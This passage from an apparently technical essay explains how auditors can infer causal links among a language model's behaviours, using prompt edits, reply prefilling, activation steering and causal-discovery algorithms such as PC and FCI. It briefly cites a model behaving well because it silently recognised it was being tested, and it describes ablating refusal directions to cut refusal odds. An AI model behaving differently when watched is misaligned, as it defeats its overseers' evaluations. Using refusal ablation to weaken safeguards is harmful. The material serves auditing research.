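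CHIVE tests whether features of the prompt cause behaviours, not whether one behaviour causes another, and each investigation measures only one behaviour. An auditor could score several behaviours before and after each edit, but an edit that changed both warmth and agreement would leave the same uncertainty as the instruction to be warmer.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the effects of edits can be predicted without running them. They gave an AI agent the conversation and a proposed edit, with or without one of three tools for reading the model's activations. None of the tools helped. On Gemma, they changed the agent's score by between −0.012 and +0.004 across a range of settings, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models trained on records of their own experiments learned to predict the effects of edits, but another model trained on the same records did equally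 well, so the models showed no sign of special access to the causes of their own behaviour.

In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues say it is often difficult to design a clean edit that isolates the suspected cause. In one example from the paper, the suspected cause of a model's good behaviour is that it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested.

### Fixing the opening of a reply

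If the interface allows it, an auditor can write the first words of the model's reply. This is the closest that black-box access comes to a hard intervention on a behaviour. The auditor's words replace those the model would have generated, so the opening no longer depends on its usual causes.

However, the auditor has set only the opening of the reply. A reply that begins "You're right" can continue "that many people believe this, but it is false", so the intervention on the whole reply's agreement is soft. The auditor should score hedging only in the words the model wrote, because any hedging in the fixed opening is the auditor's own.

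The opening can also be off-target, changing tone as well as agreement, because "You're right" is friendlier than "That is correct". An auditor can vary the two separately by writing openings that agree warmly, agree coldly, disagree warmly and disagree coldly. If hedging in the rest of the reply depends on agreement but not on tone, that supports an arrow from agreement to hedging. An opening that the model would almost never write is less informative, because the model may be reacting to how odd the text is.

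Fixing the opening of a reply tests only one direction at a time, because models write from left to right and the opening can affect only what follows it. To test the reverse arrow, from hedging to agreement, the auditor has to begin the reply with hedging and measure agreement in the rest.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which could change the equation for every behaviour. It is usually a soft intervention with unknown targets. For example, training on warm replies might make the model agree more by raising its average warmth, by strengthening the effect of warmth on agreement, or by raising agreement directly.

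A well-chosen control, such as Ibrahim and colleagues' cold-trained models, helps rule out effects of fine-tuning that do not depend on tone. But it cannot show that the tone of the training data affects errors only through the tone of the replies. Caution is warranted here because Domingues and colleagues found that training on one narrow dataset often changed many kinds of misbehaviour at once.

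### Interventions on activations

Researchers with access to a model's activations can intervene on them directly, but they face similar problems. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) studied refusal of five kinds of request: harmful, copyright-infringing, sexual, deceptive and against policy. For each kind, they compared activations under instructions to comply and to refuse, and found two directions that captured most of the variation in the difference. They removed those directions from the activations and measured the change in the model's refusal margin, the log-probability of "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY".

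Removing the directions for one kind of request affected other kinds almost as much as that kind. In Gemma-2-9B, the average change was 5.03 for the same kind of request and 4.73 for other kinds. Removing random directions had effects about 200 times smaller, so removing part of the activations does not by itself explain these changes.

The effects were often asymmetric. When Sharma and colleagues removed the against-policy directions from Gemma, the margin for harmful requests fell by 6.71, which cuts the odds of refusal by a factor of about 800. When they removed the harmful directions, the margin for against-policy requests fell by only 0.21. They suggest that some behaviours are "upstream control points", and that changing them also changes other behaviours.

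### Does asymmetry show which behaviour is upstream?

The argument from asymmetry is that if changing A changes B, but changing B does not change A, then A is upstream of B. This holds for clean interventions that change their targets enough to reveal an effect. It can fail if one intervention is much weaker than the other, or if either is off-target.

Much of the asymmetry in Sharma and colleagues' results arises because the interventions differ in strength. Removing the against-policy directions lowered Gemma's margin for against-policy requests by 8.17, while removing the harmful directions lowered its margin for harmful requests by only 0.47. The table therefore divides each intervention's effect on another kind of request by its effect on the kind it targets.

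| Model and pair | Effect of first on second | Effect of second on first | After dividing by own effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: against policy, harmful | −6.71 | −0.21 | 0.82 and 0.45 |
| Gemma: deceptive, sexual | −7.55 | +1.03 | 0.96 and 1.05 |
| Mistral: against policy, harmful | −15.32 | −0.17 | 0.95 and 1.13 |

After the adjustment, the 32-fold difference for the first pair shrinks to less than twofold, and the differences for the other two pairs almost disappear. The smallest effects are imprecise because each kind of request had only about 20 test prompts, but they give little evidence that one behaviour is upstream of another. In Llama-3-8B, the against-policy and harmful directions had similar effects on each other even before the adjustment (−3.40 and −3.08).

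The interventions were probably off-target too. Suppose a model has a general tendency to refuse that contributes to its margin on every request. If removing one set of directions lowers this tendency by 8 and removing another lowers it by 0.3, the effects will be asymmetric even if no kind of refusal influences another. The results fit this account well. In Mistral, removing the against-policy directions lowered all five margins by between 14.72 and 16.20. Sharma and colleagues removed the shared refusal component when measuring how much the directions for different requests overlap, but not when intervening.

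They link the asymmetry to how closely each set of directions aligns with the model's overall decision to refuse or comply. This explanation is closer to a common cause than to a chain of behaviours. It does not fit every case, since Gemma's deceptive directions had some of the largest effects despite lying at 75° and 88° to the decision directions.

The test requests were also separate prompts, so refusing one could not influence the reply to another, and an arrow between two kinds of refusal would have no mechanism behind it. The five margins are better understood as one behaviour, refusal, measured under five conditions. Sharma and colleagues also studied sycophancy, but they compared it across topics and did not test whether refusal affects it.

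Correcting for overlap between directions does not guarantee a clean intervention on behaviour. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) added directions to a model's activations to make it emphasise values such as accuracy or social justice. With three common methods of finding directions, the cosines between the directions were 0.70–0.85. At a cosine of 0.7, moving the activations one unit along one direction also moves them 0.7 units along another. Adding 1.96 units of the first direction and subtracting 1.37 units of the second moves the activations 1 unit along the first and 0 along the second.

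Pan and colleagues applied this correction to four values at once and asked judge models whether the steered or the original reply put more emphasis on each value. For their main method, the steered reply won 55.2% of comparisons on the target value before the correction and 56.8% after it. On the other values, it won 49.4% before the correction, which is close to no effect, and 42.9% after it. Although the correction was exact in the activations, the replies put less emphasis on values it should have left unchanged.

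An auditor who uses prompts can make the same mistake about asymmetry. Suppose "be warmer" raises warmth by 2 standard deviations and "agree more" raises agreement by 0.2. The first instruction will probably have larger side effects, regardless of which behaviour causes the other. If the effects are linear, dividing each side effect by the instruction's effect on its target behaviour corrects for this difference in strength, but not for an instruction that acts on both behaviours directly.

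## Inferring a graph from conditional independence

Clean interventions on behaviours are hard, so an auditor may prefer to start from recorded replies and work out which causal graphs could have produced the correlations among their scores. Most of the information comes from conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. In the invented chain W → A → H, warmth and hedging have a correlation of −0.34 across all replies, but zero among replies with the same level of agreement.

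### Which independences a graph implies

A rule known as d-separation gives the conditional independences that a DAG implies. To apply it, the analyst follows every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether the variables held fixed block the path. A variable in the middle of a path can have one of three roles:

- In a chain, W → A → H, fixing A blocks the path.
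- In a fork, W ← A → H, fixing A also blocks the path.
- In a collider, W → A ← H, the path is already blocked, and fixing A or any effect of A opens it.

A set of variables blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in the set, or a collider that is not in the set and has no descendant in it. The set d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models* (Chen and Bhatia, 2024) gives a more general version, m-separation, which also covers graphs with hidden common causes.

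Colliders are the least intuitive of the three. Suppose warmth and hedging are independent and each raises agreement. Among replies that agree strongly, the cold ones will then tend to hedge a lot, because something other than warmth has to account for their agreement. An auditor who analysed only the strongly agreeing replies would find a negative correlation between warmth and hedging that does not exist across all replies.

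### The Markov condition, faithfulness and causal sufficiency

The Markov condition requires each variable to be independent of its non-descendants given its direct causes, so any two variables that are d-separated in the graph are independent in the data. An analyst can therefore reject a graph that implies an independence that does not hold in the data. The condition holds in any acyclic structural causal model with independent noise terms, such as the running example.

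The Markov condition alone never justifies leaving out an arrow, because a graph that connects every pair of variables implies no independences and so is consistent with any data. The justification comes from faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data results from the graph and none from effects that cancel. If warmth and hedging are independent given agreement, a faithful graph has no arrow between them.

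Causal sufficiency is the assumption that no unmeasured variable causes two or more of the measured ones. Under this assumption, if warmth and agreement stay dependent even after conditioning on any set of the other measured variables, one must directly cause the other, so the graph has an arrow between them. If the assumption is false, a hidden common cause such as the user's distress could explain the dependence instead.

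### The PC algorithm on warmth, agreement and hedging

The PC algorithm, named after the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses all three assumptions. For normally distributed variables, it can test conditional independence with partial correlations. The partial correlation of two variables is the correlation that remains after linear regression has removed the contribution of the variables held fixed. With unlimited data, the running example gives these values:

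| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation given the third variable |
|---|---|---|
| W and A | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| A and H | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| W and H | −0.34 | 0 |

The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Connect every pair of variables with an undirected line.
2. Test each pair with nothing held fixed. All three correlations differ from zero, so all three lines stay.
3. Test each connected pair with one other variable held fixed. W and H are independent given A, so remove the line between them and record that A separated them. In larger graphs, continue with two variables held fixed, then three, and so on.
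4. Look for colliders wherever two lines meet and their far ends are not connected. Here the lines from W and H meet at A. If A were a collider, fixing it would have made W and H dependent. Because fixing A made them independent, A is not a collider.
5. Direct any remaining line for which one direction would create a new collider or a cycle. Neither line qualifies here.

The output is W – A – H, with no arrowheads. Three DAGs fit it. The table gives one set of equations for each, with coefficients and noise variances rounded to two decimals. If all the noise is normally distributed, the three systems have the same joint distribution.

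| Graph | Equations (noise variance in brackets) | Change in H when W rises by 1 | Change in H when A rises by 1 | Change in W when A rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W → A → H | W = noise (1); A = 0.8W + noise (1); H = −0.5A + noise (1) | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| W ← A → H | A = noise (1.64); W = 0.49A + noise (0.61); H = −0.5A + noise (1) | 0 | −0.5 | 0.49 |
| W ← A ← H | H = noise (1.41); A = −0.58H + noise (1.16); W = 0.49A + noise (0.61) | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |

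As with the earlier rival system, we cannot tell from recorded replies which of the three graphs is correct. But making the model warmer would reduce hedging only if the first graph is correct.

The three graphs form a Markov equivalence class, a set of DAGs that imply the same conditional independences. They share a skeleton, which is the graph's connections without their directions. Two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same colliders of the kind that step 4 looks for. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) credits this result to Verma and Pearl. The fourth way of directing the two lines, W → A ← H, has the same skeleton but a collider at A, so it belongs to a different class.

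A completed partially directed acyclic graph, or CPDAG, represents the whole class in one graph. It has an arrow where the edge points the same way in every member of the class and an undirected line where the direction varies. W – A – H is the CPDAG of this class. Some other algorithms, such as greedy equivalence search, compare how well whole graphs fit the data instead of running separate tests, but they also can't distinguish between members of a class if conditional independence is their only source of information.

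Measuring another variable sometimes determines the directions. Let F be the formality of a reply, and suppose that F raises agreement, is independent of warmth and affects hedging only through agreement. PC removes the line between W and F without conditioning on any variable. Because A was not needed to separate W from F, it is a collider between them, which gives W → A ← F. It follows that A → H, because H → A would create a second collider at A and contradict the independence of W and H given A. The class now contains a single graph. But the auditor may not find such a variable, because many of a model's behaviours correlate with one another.

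### Errors in the independence tests

With real replies, independence has to be judged with statistical tests. PC removes a line when a test fails to find dependence, so a small sample tends to produce a graph with too few lines. If two variables have a partial correlation of 0.1, an auditor needs about 780 replies for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. Mistakes also spread, because later steps rely on earlier removals. Ni notes that in a finite sample even the order in which PC receives the variables can change the graph, though later versions of the algorithm avoid this.

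A faithful system can still have very weak dependences. PC finds the right class for any one faithful system if the sample is large enough, but no single sample size is enough for all such systems. A guarantee that covers them all at one sample size needs strong faithfulness, which requires every relevant dependence to exceed some minimum size. Daskalakis, Kandiros and Yao (2025) point out in *Learning Gaussian DAG Models Without Condition Number Bounds* that this assumption can be restrictive.

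To test whether two yes-or-no behaviours are independent while holding eight others fixed, an auditor has to compare replies within each of the 2⁸ = 256 combinations of those eight, many of which may be rare. The number of replies needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of variables held fixed, as Chen and Bhatia explain.

Noisy grading can produce the opposite mistake, a false connection. Suppose random error makes up a fifth of the variance in a grader's agreement scores. Holding the score constant does not hold agreement completely constant, so warmth and hedging keep a partial correlation of −0.09. With about 900 replies, the test has an 80% chance of detecting this correlation, in which case PC keeps a line between them. Collecting more replies makes this error more likely. Causal sufficiency fails here because true agreement is an unmeasured common cause of its own score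 and of hedging.

### FCI and graphs with hidden common causes

The FCI (Fast Causal Inference) algorithm does not assume causal sufficiency. Like PC, it starts with every pair connected and removes lines when it finds independences. Its rules for directing the remaining lines differ from PC's because a dependence between two variables may come from a hidden common cause.

The output is a partial ancestral graph, or PAG, in which each edge has a mark at both ends. An arrowhead at a variable means that it does not cause the variable at the other end, and a tail (a plain line end) means that it does. A circle means that the data do not determine which is true. "Cause" here includes indirect causes, so an arrow in a PAG, unlike one in a DAG, does not have to mean a direct effect.

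| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X causes Y, directly or through other variables |
| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other, and they share a hidden common cause |
| X o→ Y | Y does not cause X; X causes Y, or they share a hidden common cause, or both |
| X o–o Y | X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or neither may cause the other |

On the running example, FCI returns W o–o A o–o H. This PAG covers the three graphs that PC leaves, as well as systems such as the earlier rival, in which the user's distress drives both warmth and agreement. The auditor learns only that A is not a collider and that W and H are connected only through A. With noisy grades for agreement, FCI would connect all three variables with circles at every end, which is correct but uninformative.

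Adding formality also helps FCI, which returns W o→ A ←o F and A → H. The arrow from agreement to hedging holds even though FCI allows for hidden common causes. If a hidden variable caused both A and H, A would be a collider between W and that variable, and conditioning on A would make W and H dependent, but in the data they are independent given A. Whether warmth causes agreement remains open, because the circle at W allows for a hidden common cause of the two.

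### Using the shape of the noise

Conditional independence is only one property of a distribution. With further assumptions about the equations or the noise, an analyst can sometimes identify a single graph in an equivalence class without intervening.

One such set of assumptions is LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, which Ni dates to 2006. It assumes linear equations, no hidden common causes and independent noise terms that are not normally distributed. Take the pair W and A from the running example, where W = U₁ and A = 0.8U₁ + U₂. Regressing A on W leaves the residual U₂, which is independent of W. Regressing W on A leaves

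W − 0.49A = 0.61U₁ − 0.49U₂.

This residual is uncorrelated with A, as regression residuals always are, but it contains the same two noise terms as A. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, the residual and A can be independent only if both noise terms are normal. If either is not normal, the residual is independent of the predictor only when the regression runs in the true causal direction.

The same comparison extends to additive-noise models, which use nonlinear equations of the form A = f(W) + noise. For most nonlinear functions, no equation of this form fits in the reverse direction.

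These methods rely on an assumption about how the data arise instead of on an experiment, and behaviour scores often violate that assumption. A score between 0 and 1 has less room to vary near its limits, so its noise depends on its causes. If each data point is an average over hundreds of replies, the noise from variation between replies is close to normally distributed, which leaves less of the non-normality that LiNGAM uses. Measurement error and hidden common causes also add terms to the equations.

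Even with normal noise, a linear graph is identifiable if all the noise terms have the same variance. Daskalakis and colleagues describe a procedure that places the variable with the smallest variance first in the causal order. It then repeatedly adds the variable with the smallest variance left after accounting for those already placed. In the running example, every noise term has variance 1. The variances of W, A and H are 1, 1.64 and 1.41, so W comes first. After accounting for W, the remaining variances of A and H are 1 and 1.25, so A comes second. The procedure recovers W → A → H.

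If the auditor doubles every warmth score, perhaps by using a ten-point scale instead of a five-point one, the variance of W becomes 4. H then has the smallest variance, and the same procedure returns W ← A ← H, with every arrow reversed. Because the units of warmth and hedging are arbitrary, an auditor has little reason to assume equal noise variances. Ni similarly warns that standardising the variables first is not harmless for methods that rely on variances.

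### An application to image classifiers

The work that comes closest to using these algorithms for a black-box audit is a paper on image classifiers by Sani and colleagues, first posted in 2020 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Their graphs link interpretable features of an image to one output, the classifier's prediction. The method needs only the predictions and a set of images with labelled features.

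Sani and colleagues run FCI with one piece of background knowledge, that the prediction does not cause any feature, since a classifier's output cannot change the image it classifies. They use FCI rather than PC because a list of interpretable features will usually leave out some that matter, and an omitted feature can act as a hidden common cause.

In a simulation, Sani and colleagues generated black-and-white images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles. A true label made both kinds of bar more likely, vertical bars made horizontal bars more likely, and horizontal bars and circles each made triangles more likely. A neural network trained on 2,500 images detected the shapes, and a logistic regression trained on 20,000 images used the detections to predict the label. The regression weights were 1.56 for horizontal bars, 1.28 for vertical bars, and less than 0.1 for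 circles and triangles. The classifier, which was 77.89% accurate, had an intercept of −1.83, so it predicted the label only when both kinds of bar were present, regardless of the other shapes.

They then left horizontal bars out of the data, as an auditor with an incomplete list of features might, and ran FCI on the rest. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction and correctly put a double-headed arrow between triangles and the prediction.

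The case for the double-headed arrow relies on the circles. Circles are independent of the prediction but become dependent on it once we condition on triangles, so triangles are a collider and do not cause the prediction. By the background knowledge, the prediction does not cause triangles either. That leaves a hidden common cause, here the horizontal bar. An auditor would learn that triangles are irrelevant and that an important feature is missing. The simulation covers only one graph, so it illustrates the method but does not measure how often it fails.

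The bird study used a public collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes. Sani and colleagues grouped the birds into nine classes, balanced the classes to leave 3,538 images, and merged the attributes into 26. Their network classified 86.57% of 529 test images correctly. They ran FCI on 50 bootstrap samples (datasets drawn at random with replacement from the original) and counted how often each attribute appeared as a cause or possible cause. They held at most four variables fixed in any test to limit computation. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were the most stable causes, while wing colour did not appear to matter.

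In the chest X-ray study, the network separated 120 X-rays showing pneumonia from 120 with no findings, and was right on 74.55% of 55 test images. The features were seven other findings, taken automatically from radiologists' reports. Over 100 bootstrap samples, the findings most consistently identified as possible causes of the network's output were atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung). Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

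The X-ray result is weaker evidence than it looks. Every control image had a report with no findings, so none of the controls has any of the seven features. Any finding therefore marks an image in this dataset as a pneumonia case, even if that finding has little to do with pneumonia in other patients. A finding could correlate with the prediction because of how the team chose the images, and their graphs do not represent that kind of selection.

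Neither study can confirm its graph, because nobody knows which features the networks use. A graph that is stable across bootstrap samples may still be wrong, because a bias in the original data recurs in every sample. Where an auditor can edit the input, it is more convincing to change a feature directly and check whether the output changes. Sani and colleagues mention that Google's image-labelling service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as "gun". When users recoloured the skin light beige, the label changed to "monocular".

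### Comparison with feature-importance methods

Sani and colleagues also applied two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, to the same networks. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image and highlights the regions that count for or against the predicted class. SHAP assigns each pixel a share of the prediction, based on Shapley values from game theory. Both methods highlighted the bird or the lungs. But wing shape and wing pattern occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the wing does not show which one matters to the classifier. The methods also explain one image at a time, whereas a causal graph describes the classifier's behaviour across a set of images.

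Much of this contrast arises because FCI received labelled features such as "wing pattern", while LIME and SHAP received pixels. A closer comparison would give all the methods the same labelled features.

One theoretical example does so for Shapley values. Let the prediction be

Ŷ = μ₀Z₁Z₃ + μ₁Z₁ + μ₂Z₂,

and let the analyst omit Z₃. For an input where Z₁ equals its average, the analyst calculates a Shapley value of zero for Z₁. The correct value is −½μ₀ Cov(Z₁, Z₃), which is not zero if Z₁ and Z₃ are correlated and μ₀ is not zero. Omitting one cause can thus distort the apparent importance of another, even when the calculation adjusts for the remaining features. FCI allows for such omissions, at the price of leaving some edges undecided.

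### When every node is an output

Graphs that end in a prediction are easier to recover than graphs among behaviours. Chen and Bhatia show this for the case where the features are all of a model's inputs. In that case, the prediction causes no feature, and no hidden variable causes both a feature and the prediction. If every combination of feature values can occur, a feature is a direct cause of the prediction exactly when the two are dependent given all the other features. Finding the direct causes therefore requires neither interventions nor the faithfulness assumption. Sani and colleagues can assume only that the prediction causes no feature, because their features are summaries of the image rather than the network's inputs.

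In a graph of warmth (W), agreement (A) and hedging (H), every node is an output and neither constraint holds. Agreement may affect hedging, or hedging may affect agreement, and something unmeasured may affect both. Chen and Bhatia's test would also give wrong answers, for example in the graph W → A ← H, where warmth and hedging are dependent when agreement is held fixed even though neither causes the other.

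In the shapes simulation, FCI's rules without the first constraint would still establish that triangles do not cause the prediction, but would leave open whether the prediction causes triangles. The edge between vertical bars and the prediction would have a circle at both ends, so the auditor could not rule out either as a cause of the other. In the running example, knowing that hedging causes neither of the other behaviours would rule out W ← A ← H and, under causal sufficiency, establish A → H.

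An auditor can infer some causal directions from the order in which a model writes. If the auditor scores warmth in the opening sentence, agreement in the next and hedging in the remainder, later scores cannot affect earlier ones. Under causal sufficiency, meaning that the scored variables have no hidden common causes, that order directs every line in the skeleton. However, these variables describe only parts of the reply, and the warmth of one sentence may be a poor guide to the warmth of the whole. Even with one fixed prompt, the variables may also have hidden common causes, such as unscored properties of the earlier text or reasoning that the model writes first and the interface hides.

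## Inferring a graph from the effects of interventions

Three causal graphs fit the recorded replies of the running example equally well: W → A → H, W ← A → H and W ← A ← H. If the auditor can set agreement from outside, one experiment is enough to tell them apart. Changing agreement affects only hedging in the first graph, both hedging and warmth in the second, and only warmth in the third.

Setting warmth instead would be less informative. It changes agreement and hedging if the graph is W → A → H, but it changes neither in the other two graphs, so the auditor could not tell those two apart. Most of the methods below assume that the auditor can set each behaviour cleanly, which is often the hardest part with a language model.

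### Change sets

The change set of an intervention is the set of variables whose distributions it changes. In *Causal Discovery from Changes*, Tian and Pearl (2013) explain how to infer causal order from such changes. Altering how a variable responds to its causes can affect only that variable and its descendants, the variables it influences directly or indirectly. Tian and Pearl also assume that every descendant does change, which they call influentiality. The change set then shows exactly which variables are descendants. They trace the idea to the economist Kevin Hoover, who studied how events such as tax reforms altered the statistics of employment and the money supply. The investigator doesn't have to cause the change, but does have to know which variable it acted on.

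An intervention may affect a downstream variable only indirectly. The graph W → A → H has the same change sets as a graph with an extra arrow from W to H, for example with H = −0.2W − 0.5A + U₃. In both graphs, setting warmth changes agreement and hedging, setting agreement changes only hedging, and setting hedging changes neither of the others. We therefore cannot tell from the change sets whether warmth affects hedging directly.

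Single interventions therefore reveal only the graph's transitive closure, which has an arrow from each variable to everything downstream of it. With more variables, many graphs can share one closure. Suppose ten behaviours form a line in which each directly affects the next. The nine arrows along the line must exist, but each of the other 36 forward arrows could be present or absent, so 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, graphs have the same change sets.

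Further assumptions about the system can remove this ambiguity. *Causal Discovery in Action* (Panayiotou and Şimşek, 2026) studies chain-reaction machines, in which a ball might topple a domino that presses a button. It assumes that each object has only one direct trigger and cannot move if that trigger fails. Blocking one object at a time then identifies the whole graph. By the paper's formula, blocking each of ten objects 15 times gives at least a 95% chance of recovering the correct graph, provided that every object not downstream of the blocked one still moves at least half the time. Behaviours are unlikely to meet these assumptions, since agreement can have several causes and a model can still agree when its reply is cold.

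### Leave-one-out discovery

An auditor can test for a direct effect by holding all the other variables fixed. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, describe this procedure as leave-one-out causal discovery. They use it as one step in a method for identifying agents, which they define roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects on the world. For each ordered pair of variables X and Y, the procedure is:

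1. Set every variable except X and Y to some combination of values.
2. Set X to two different values in turn, and compare the distributions of Y.
3. If the distributions differ, draw an arrow from X to Y and go on to the next pair.
4. If not, try other values of X and other combinations. If Y never changes, draw no arrow.

When agreement is held fixed, varying warmth does not affect hedging in W → A → H, but it does in the graph with the extra arrow. Kenton and colleagues state that the procedure returns the correct graph when the distributions are known exactly, even if the graph contains cycles. Hidden common causes do not cause errors either, because the auditor sets every variable except the one being measured.

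For ten yes-or-no behaviours, the procedure requires 23,040 comparisons, because there are 90 ordered pairs and, for each pair, the other eight behaviours have 2⁸ = 256 combinations of values. Some comparisons can share data, but the auditor still needs replies for each behaviour under all 2⁹ = 512 settings of the other nine, or 5,120 conditions in total.

Sampling error further increases the number of replies needed. A single significant difference is enough to draw an arrow, so an auditor who ran all 256 tests for an unconnected pair at the 5% level would almost certainly draw a false one. The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by the total number of tests. With rates near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference then requires about 1,560 replies per condition instead of about 400, or 8 million replies in total. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient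 methods exist but usually need stronger assumptions.

### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculate how far such assumptions can reduce the number of experiments. They assume no hidden common causes, feedback or sample selection bias. They also assume faithfulness and unlimited data, so that the auditor knows every conditional independence in each experiment, and these are exactly the ones the graph implies.

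An experiment here randomises one or more variables independently of each other and records the rest. If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are always enough to identify a graph of N variables, and some graphs require that many. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables, the number of experiments falls to log₂ N, rounded down, plus 1. For eight behaviours, the auditor needs at most seven single-variable experiments or four multi-variable ones.

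Single-variable experiments are enough here because Eberhardt and colleagues use conditional independence within each experiment as well as the change sets, which are not enough on their own. When the auditor randomises warmth in W → A → H, warmth and hedging are independent given agreement, but they remain dependent if there is also an arrow from W to H.

What an experiment reveals about a pair of variables depends on how many of the two it randomises:

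- If it randomises one, it shows whether that variable directly affects the other.
- If it randomises neither, it shows whether the two are connected, but not always in which direction.
- If it randomises both, it reveals nothing about the pair, because it removes any arrow between them.

To settle how two behaviours are causally related, the auditor needs one experiment that randomises just one of them, and another that randomises either neither or just the other. For eight behaviours, the auditor can plan this by numbering them from 000 to 111 in binary. The first experiment randomises the four behaviours whose first digit is 1, and the second and third experiments do the same for the second and third digits. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises just one of the two behaviours. But all three experiments randomise behaviour 111, so none of them can show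 what affects it, and the auditor adds a fourth experiment that randomises nothing. With seven behaviours, the auditor can leave the number 111 unused and needs just three experiments.

If at most k variables can be randomised at once, and k is less than N/2, the number of experiments needed in the worst case is

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k.

For 16 behaviours, this gives 15 experiments when k is 1, 11 when k is 2 and 7 when k is 4. With no limit on k, 5 are enough.

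These bounds are on the number of experiments, not replies, and an experiment that randomises many behaviours may need a very large sample for its independence tests. The bounds also do not apply when the data come from a mix of systems with different graphs. An auditor could create such a mix by pooling replies to personal and technical questions, if warmth affects agreement for only one kind of question.

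### Interventional equivalence classes

An auditor who runs fewer experiments than this will often be left with several candidate graphs. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, work out which graphs a given set of hard interventions cannot distinguish. Two graphs are equivalent if they meet both of these conditions:

1. They belong to the same Markov equivalence class.
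2. For each experiment, they still have the same skeleton as each other after the arrows into the variables that it sets are deleted.

In the three graphs of the running example, setting agreement deletes the arrows into A. This leaves only the connection between A and H in W → A → H, both connections in W ← A → H, and only the connection between W and A in W ← A ← H. The three skeletons differ, so no two of the graphs are equivalent. Setting warmth instead leaves W → A → H intact but deletes the connection between W and A in the other two graphs, which therefore remain equivalent.

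For each variable, this test requires at least one experiment that does not intervene on it. If an auditor sets warmth in every experiment, an arrow from agreement to warmth looks the same as no connection. A baseline with no intervention always meets the requirement for every variable.

Prompts are usually soft interventions, and *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (Yang, Katcoff and Uhler, 2018) extends the result to these. The method adds a node to the graph for each intervention, with arrows to the variables that intervention targets. Two graphs are equivalent if their enlarged graphs are Markov equivalent, which the auditor can check by comparing skeletons and colliders. Let I be an instruction that raises agreement and affects nothing else directly. If the original graph is W → A → H, the enlarged graph has the collider I → A ← W. If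 the original is W ← A ← H, the collider is I → A ← H, and if it is W ← A → H, there is no collider. A soft intervention on agreement therefore distinguishes the three graphs as well as a hard one does.

In general, soft and hard interventions on the same targets leave the same candidates if the auditor also has baseline data and there are no hidden common causes. Without a baseline, soft interventions can be less informative. For example, hard interventions on warmth and on agreement, in separate experiments, are enough to find the direction of an arrow between them, but soft ones may not be. Hard interventions can also be more informative when there are hidden common causes. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions* (Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu, 2025) gives an example that corresponds to W → A → H with a hidden cause of A and H, where only a hard intervention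 on A can show whether W also affects H directly.

Eberhardt and colleagues point out that a hard intervention on two connected variables at once hides the effect of one on the other. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Gaussian Structural Causal Models under Unknown Interventions* (2022) instead uses interventions that change a variable's noise but keep the influence of its causes, so the arrow between the two variables stays in place. It finds that its equivalence class is never larger than Hauser and Bühlmann's.

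### When the targets are unknown

Unlike average scores, the scores of individual replies can show whether the earlier instruction to be warmer also acted directly on agreement, provided that nothing unmeasured affects both warmth and agreement. If the instruction acts only on warmth, equally warm replies will agree to the same extent with and without it.

Squires, Wang and Uhler (2019), in *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets*, use comparisons of this kind to find the targets and the graph together. They show that, in principle, as much of the graph can be recovered without knowing the targets as with them, under the extra assumption that whenever an intervention targets a variable, that variable's distribution changes, whichever of the other variables the analyst conditions on.

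Their counterexample shows why this assumption is needed. Suppose that warmth (W) has variance 1 and that agreement (A) follows A = W + noise of variance 1. An intervention on agreement changes its equation to A = 0.5W + noise of variance 1.75. The variance of agreement is 2 before and after, so its distribution stays the same. If the noise is normally distributed, an intervention on warmth in the reversed graph, A → W, can produce the same data. The auditor then cannot tell which behaviour is the cause or which the intervention targeted.

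When there may also be hidden common causes, not knowing the targets of an intervention usually leaves more candidate graphs. *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions with Unknown Targets*, by Jaber, Kocaoglu and colleagues, gives an example that fits the instruction to be warmer. Two graphs are compatible with the same data. In one, warmth affects agreement, a hidden variable affects both, and the instruction acts only on warmth. In the other, agreement affects warmth and the instruction acts on both.

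Xu, Taeb and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets*, search for the graph and the intervention targets with an exact optimisation method. For each variable and each possible set of direct causes, the program finds the pattern of targets that best explains the data. It then chooses one set of causes per variable to get the best score without creating a cycle. In simulations, the method found a solution and proved it was the best-scoring one in 126 of 180 runs, compared with 34 for a more direct formulation of the same problem. The method assumes, among other things, linear equations, normal noise and no hidden common causes. If the assumptions fail or the sample is small, the best-scoring graph can still be wrong.

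### Effects that cancel

Tian and Pearl's method and Eberhardt and colleagues' bounds both assume that effects along different paths do not cancel. To see what happens when they do, add a direct effect of 0.4 from warmth to hedging:

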